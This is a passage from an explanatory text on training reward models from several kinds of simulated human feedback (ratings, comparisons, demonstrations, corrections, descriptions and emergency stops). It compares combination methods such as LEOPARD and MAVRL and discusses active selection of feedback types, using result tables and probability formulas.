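To compare equal amounts of each type, Metz and colleagues generated the feedback by computer for their 2025 experiments. They used ten simulated tasks: six in which a body with joints learns to run, hop or swim, three driving tasks, and one in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. For each task they trained expert agents on the true reward function and saved copies at 20 stages of training. They then recorded clips of up to 50 steps from these copies, so the clips ranged from clumsy to skilled. A program labelled them as follows:

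| Type | How the program made each label |
|---|---|
| Rating | Divided the range of true returns into ten equal bands and gave the clip its band, from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Preferred the clip with the higher true return, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | Restarted the task where a clip began, let several experts continue, and kept the best attempt |
| Correction | Paired that attempt with the original clip if it was better |
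| Description | Grouped similar states and actions, and gave the average member of each group the group's average true reward |
| Descriptive preference | Preferred the group with the higher average true reward |

With 10,000 error-free labels each, all six types of feedback could train useful reward models. In three of the tasks, some types produced agents as good as the experts. In others, such as the swimmer and the four-legged "ant", agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. The two descriptive types usually did best, although demonstrations did best on the swimmer. With fewer labels, every type did worse, but the drop was relatively small for comparisons and larger for ratings and descriptions.

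Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback. For most types they altered the true rewards before the program made its labels, and for demonstrations they altered the recorded states and actions. Reward models trained on descriptions were the most stable, while those trained on ratings and comparisons deviated more from the true reward. Moderate errors sometimes produced better agents, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect that errors mostly affected pairs of nearly equal quality, so the reward model learned more from clear differences.

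The correlation between a reward model's scores and the true reward hardly predicted how well the agent would do. On the ant, reward models with a high correlation produced mediocre agents. Correlations were lower on the simulated humanoid, but some agents came close to the experts, particularly with demonstrations.

This can happen because an agent only needs the right actions to score highest, and many reward functions that look quite different have the same best policy. The researchers also measured correlation on recorded clips, and an agent in training may reach situations that no clip contains. A developer who checks a reward model only against old recordings could therefore reject a good model or accept a bad one.

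### Built-in advantages

Descriptions succeeded in large part because of how the program generated them. Each simulated description gives the learner the exact average true reward for a small region of states and actions, so 10,000 of them come close to a table of the reward function. A comparison gives only one bit of information about up to 100 steps.

To give descriptive feedback of this kind, a person would have to assign the right number to a set of averaged joint angles and speeds. The average of several postures may not be a posture the robot can take. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people, and cite earlier work that shows people clusters of similar situations. A description such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is much easier to give, but it contains no number, and the robot has to be able to recognize a kitchen.

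Demonstrations also had an advantage because they came from agents already trained on the true reward, usually for a million steps or more, whereas few people could control every joint of a simulated humanoid. But the reward model was trained to compare each demonstration only with a clip of random behaviour. It could learn to distinguish skilled behaviour from random behaviour without learning to rank two mediocre attempts, which may be why its scores followed the true reward less closely.

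Equal numbers of labels don't mean equal effort either. The people in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took three to five seconds per comparison, so 10,000 comparisons would take one person 8 to 14 hours. Giving 10,000 demonstrations of 50 steps means choosing half a million actions. The error test has a similar weakness. The same noise setting changes a score for one type of feedback and the robot's recorded joint values for another, so the test doesn't show which type people would get wrong more often.

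The experiments show that comparisons are not inherently better than other types of feedback for training a reward model. They can't show which type a developer should collect from people, because that depends on costs and on the mistakes people make, both of which the simulation had to assume.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Developers have long combined kinds of feedback by using one after another. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents for Atari games on demonstrations and then on preferences, and Erdem Bıyık and colleagues did something similar for robots in work published in 2022. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in the same order, first to imitate answers that people had written and then on people's rankings of the model's own answers.

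Starting with demonstrations makes sense because an untrained agent usually performs so poorly that comparing two of its attempts teaches it little. Demonstrations quickly make its attempts worth comparing, and comparisons can then help it outperform its teacher. But Brown and colleagues point out that training on comparisons can erase what the agent learned only from the demonstrations.

Their own method, LEOPARD, trains one reward model on comparisons and demonstrations together throughout, instead of in separate stages. It treats both as partial orderings of trajectories. They tested it on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs per setting and computer-generated feedback. The table gives the final true reward, which has a different scale in each task. For the older methods, it shows the best of four training settings.

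| Method and feedback | Cheetah | Cliff walk | Moon landing | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, half of each | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| LEOPARD, good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons and both sorts of demonstration | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |
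| Older method, demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| Older method, half of each in two stages | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

LEOPARD did far better than the two-stage method with the same mixture, partly because the two-stage method did so badly. In every task, the two-stage method scored lower than its first stage alone did with the whole budget spent on demonstrations. That fits the worry about forgetting, although the two-stage method also had only half as many demonstrations. LEOPARD also used a ranking of the demonstrations, which the older method couldn't use.

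In LEOPARD, mixing types of feedback helped avoid poor results but did not consistently improve performance. An even split of comparisons and demonstrations gave the best result only on the cheetah, where its lead was within the margin of error. But the mixture was never the worst choice, and on the cliff walk the learner succeeded with it after failing with comparisons alone. Bad demonstrations, which show what to avoid, helped on the cliff walk but hurt on the cheetah and the ant, possibly because they replaced more useful feedback.

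### Averaging reward models

Another simple approach is to train a separate reward model for each type of feedback and average their scores. Metz and colleagues did this with all six types. On the cheetah, the average did as well as the best single type. On a two-legged walker it did no better than a typical single type, and sometimes worse.

Averaging separately trained models can fail because their scores may have different scales. Suppose a model trained on comparisons gives the living room 1 and the kitchen 0, while a model trained on ratings wrongly gives the living room 5 and the kitchen 7. The averages are 3 and 3.5, so the robot charges in the kitchen. The second model outweighs the first because its scores are on a larger scale.

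Rescaling the scores fixes this but still gives a bad model as much weight as a good one. Metz and colleagues rescaled the scores in a preliminary experiment on the cheetah, and every pair of feedback types without corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type in that experiment, and mixtures that included them did worse. The researchers also tried giving less weight to models whose predictions were more uncertain, but a model can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

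### Fitting one reward function to everything

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, fit a single reward function to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops together. A neural network estimates the reward for each state and action, along with its uncertainty. For each type of feedback, a separate formula gives the probability that a person with that reward function would have responded as they did. Training looks for rewards that make all the responses probable:

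total score = Σ log P(response | reward function)

where the sum runs over every response of every type. The full method also penalises rewards that stray far from a starting guess or contradict its estimates of long-term value.

Comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, and demonstrations use the exponential choice rule for each action. Ratings, which fitted that rule badly, get a formula of their own. The scale has *cutpoints* ψ that separate neighbouring ratings, and

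P(rating k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R)

where R is the trajectory's total reward and F(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). If the cutpoints on either side of a "3" are 0 and 2, a trajectory worth 1 gets a 3 with probability 0.46, and the learner can work backwards from the rating. It learns the cutpoints too, so they needn't be evenly spaced.

For emergency stops, the chance that the person intervenes at step τ, if they haven't already, is

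1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δₜ)

where Δₜ is how much worse the action at step t was than the best one available, and the sum covers every step so far. A larger λ means a less patient person, and a ρ below 1 makes older mistakes count for less. A stop is therefore evidence that something has recently gone wrong.

In small gridworlds, each type of feedback gave information about different parts of the grid. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but left the rest of the grid uncertain. Comparisons covered more ground but sometimes overrated places that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about its surroundings, and stops identified the places to avoid.

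Adding up log-probabilities removes the need to choose how many comparisons a demonstration is worth, because the formulas determine it. On a scale where 0 is a random agent and 100 is an agent trained on the true reward, the method with all four types of feedback scored 100, 100 and 95 on three grids and 94 on the moon landing. Averaging separate reward models scored 94, 55, 47 and 60 on the same tasks.

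These mixtures contained far more feedback than any single type did, however. On each grid the learner received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 chances to stop the agent and one demonstration. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a fixed total of 64 items on each grid and 256 on the moon landing:

| Task | Best single type | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
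| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| Moon landing | 115.7 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

Much of the four-way mixture's success on the grids evidently came from having more feedback. When the total amount of feedback was fixed, the right pair of types sometimes did much better than any one type alone, but dividing the budget among all four usually didn't. The column for pairs also makes them look better than a typical pair would, because it shows only the best of six. For each mixture, Baur and colleagues searched for the best way to divide the budget by checking how well the resulting agents performed, which a developer couldn't do without the true reward function.

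The method can use any feedback for which someone can write a probability formula, but it does not yet have one for descriptions. All the feedback it used was simulated.

### When one type is wrong

Baur and colleagues tested whether a mixture of feedback types still works when one type is wrong. They made each type very unreliable in turn, while the learner continued to treat it as reliable. The table shows the four-way mixture's scores on two grids. With reliable feedback, it scored 100 on both.

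| Unreliable type | Grid with a cliff | Grid with sparse rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 90 | 90 |
| Ratings | 100 | 100 |
| Stops | 100 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 38 | 50 |
| All four | 43 | 50 |

Errors in comparisons, ratings and stops did little harm to the mixture. With comparisons alone, errors cut performance from 80 to 20 on the grid with sparse rewards. But a single bad demonstration hurt the mixture about as much as making all four types of feedback unreliable, even though hundreds of other responses contradicted it.

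The choice rule suggests why. The learner assumed β = 10 for demonstrations, which makes an action worth one point less than the best about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen. A demonstrator who takes such an action therefore gives the learner strong evidence against the true reward function. For comparisons, the learner assumed β = 5. When the average rewards of two clips differ by half a point, a correct choice favours the true reward function by a factor of only 12 over one that reverses the two clips. It would take four such comparisons to cancel one bad step in a demonstration, and a demonstration has many steps.

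The formulas therefore replace hand-set weights with weights that depend on β. If the learner overestimates a type's reliability, that type can heavily outweigh the others. The test was harsh because these demonstrations were close to random, but it gives developers a good reason to assume a lower β for demonstrations that are hard to give.

### Choosing which kind to ask for

A learner can also avoid poor feedback by asking for a different kind. Ghosal and colleagues had a simulated robot choose between demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops by estimating how much it would learn from each possible question *x*:

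expected gain = Σ P(c | x) · KL(P(r | c, x) ‖ P(r))

The sum runs over the answers *c* that the person might give, and the KL divergence measures how much each answer would shift the robot's beliefs about the reward function *r*.

In the example of the robot and the rug, the best type of feedback to request depends on β. If the robot assumes β = 1 for all feedback, it expects 0.32 bits from a demonstration and 0.16 from a comparison, so it requests a demonstration. But if the controls are awkward, and the owner's true β is 0.5 for demonstrations and 2 for comparisons, a demonstration provides only 0.09 bits, while a comparison would provide 0.47. The robot therefore requests the less informative type of feedback, and it will also give the demonstration too much weight because it overestimates β for demonstrations.

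Ghosal and colleagues separated these two mistakes by giving the robot the right β only for choosing questions or only for interpreting answers. When people were very reliable at comparisons and very unreliable at demonstrations, using the right β to choose questions mattered a great deal. When demonstrations were the most reliable type but the robot overestimated the reliability of all three, using the right β to interpret answers had a significant effect. In their study with seven people, estimating β helped particularly when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

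Starting with demonstrations is therefore good advice only if the demonstrator is reliable enough. The method also does not account for the time and effort each answer takes. In the rug example at β = 1, a demonstration is worth exactly two comparisons, so an owner who needs a minute to steer the robot but four seconds to compare two clips would do better to compare clips.

Choosing good questions can matter more than combining types of feedback. The algorithm from Larian and colleagues, which picks both the environments and the questions, had zero loss in new gridworld layouts with any single type of feedback, so adding a second type could not reduce it further. In a second world, which contained lava, its loss was close to zero both with single types and with demonstrations plus one other type.

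When questions were chosen at random, the ranking of feedback types depended on the world. In the lava world, emergency stops did better than comparisons because the stops came just before the agent entered the lava, by far the most important thing to learn about. Comparisons were less informative because two randomly chosen trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched the lava.

Their algorithm has a large advantage over a robot in a home because, acting as a teacher, it starts with the true reward function and can pick the questions that best reveal it. Ghosal and colleagues' robot has to choose its questions while its estimate of what the person wants is still uncertain.
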